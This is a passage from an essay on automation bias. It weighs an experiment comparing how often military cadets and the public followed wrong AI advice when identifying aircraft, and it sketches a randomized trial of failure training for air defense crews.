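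The cadets were also less willing than the public to change their answers when the adviser was human. Across all rounds, the cadets switched after 6.5 percent of the AI's recommendations and 6.1 percent of the human analyst's, while the public switched after 12.1 and 11.1 percent. The cadets may therefore have been surer of themselves in general.

Knowledge of AI doesn't explain the gap either. Cadets scored much higher on the index of AI background, but after controlling for group, people with higher scores were not measurably less likely to follow wrong advice. A difference would be expected if lessons about AI had protected the cadets. Training in decision-making could have protected them instead, but the experiment didn't measure that training.

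One result does suggest that cadets' trust was better calibrated than the public's. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested, while the public hardly responded to the description. Operators should respond to evidence of testing, but in this experiment the adviser described as extensively tested was no more accurate than the other one, because the researchers had randomized its answers. Operators can safely rely on such assurances only to the extent that the testing behind them is sound.

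The two surveys were also three years apart, 2022 for the public and 2025 for the cadets, and chatbots had become familiar in between. Kahn and colleagues give three replies:

- Identifying an aircraft from its shape doesn't depend on technological knowledge, so the task was no easier in 2025.
- It isn't clear that the average person's understanding of AI changed much, especially outside the United States.
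- The most important difference between the groups is the cadets' training, which the age of the public data doesn't affect.

The first reply is sound but addresses people's eyesight, while the concern is their trust in AI. The second is plausible for people in general but less so for university students under 26. The third assumes what the experiment is supposed to test. The researchers also write that the cadets' greater familiarity with AI is "undoubtedly" due in part to new tools released since 2022. A new public survey would settle the question fairly cheaply.

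The experiment has other limits as evidence about missile crews. It didn't measure errors of omission, because participants without advice had no second chance to correct themselves. Skitka's instruction had failed to reduce those errors. Everyone also had to answer before seeing the advice, which is known to reduce over-reliance. A Patriot operator, by contrast, sees the computer's label as soon as the track appears.

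The AI was also wrong about half the time. Real systems are right far more often. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. The cadets were not tired or in danger either. The survey typically took 12 minutes, and mistakes had no consequences for them.

Kahn and colleagues want similar experiments with sergeants, officers from other services and mid-career personnel. These would show whether the result extends beyond cadets of about 22. But comparing soldiers with civilians would still leave the cause uncertain, however many soldiers took part.

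### A trial that could settle it

A decisive trial would randomly assign training to people who operate a real system. An army could give failure training to half of a group of qualified air defense crews. The training would include both missed tracks and false labels, and a coach would explain each failure. The other crews would spend as many hours on ordinary exercises, since extra practice might help by itself. Members of a crew would all have to receive the same training, because they learn from one another.

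The test would take place in a simulator several weeks later. The computer would be right almost all the time, as it is in service. It would label a returning jet as a missile at one unpredictable point and fail to report a drone at another. At least one fault should be of a kind no crew had seen in training, because experience with one failure didn't carry over to another in the experiments by Manzey's team. The evaluators shouldn't know which training a crew had received.

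Researchers testing this training would need to count correct engagements as well as errors. A crew that refused every recommendation to fire would never shoot down a friendly jet on the computer's advice, but it would also let every missile through. The researchers should also record what each crew checked before deciding.

The same trial could also test whether the training still works when crews are tired. Each crew could take the test twice with different faults, once after normal sleep and once near the end of a long night watch. Half the crews would take it tired first, so that improvement from practice couldn't hide a decline from fatigue.

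The number of crews needed depends on the size of the effect the army wants to detect. The computer's first failure is the most informative, because each crew will be more alert afterward. If each crew provides only that one result, a standard calculation suggests that about a dozen crews in each group would give a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Bahner and colleagues found at the first missed fault. For a difference like the one between the cadets and the public, 8 percent against 18 percent, the army would need about 200 crews in each group.

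Few armies could spare 400 crews for an experiment, but an army could add the staged faults to exercises that crews already have to complete, introduce the new training gradually, and draw lots to decide which units get it first. Allies that use the same weapon could pool their results.
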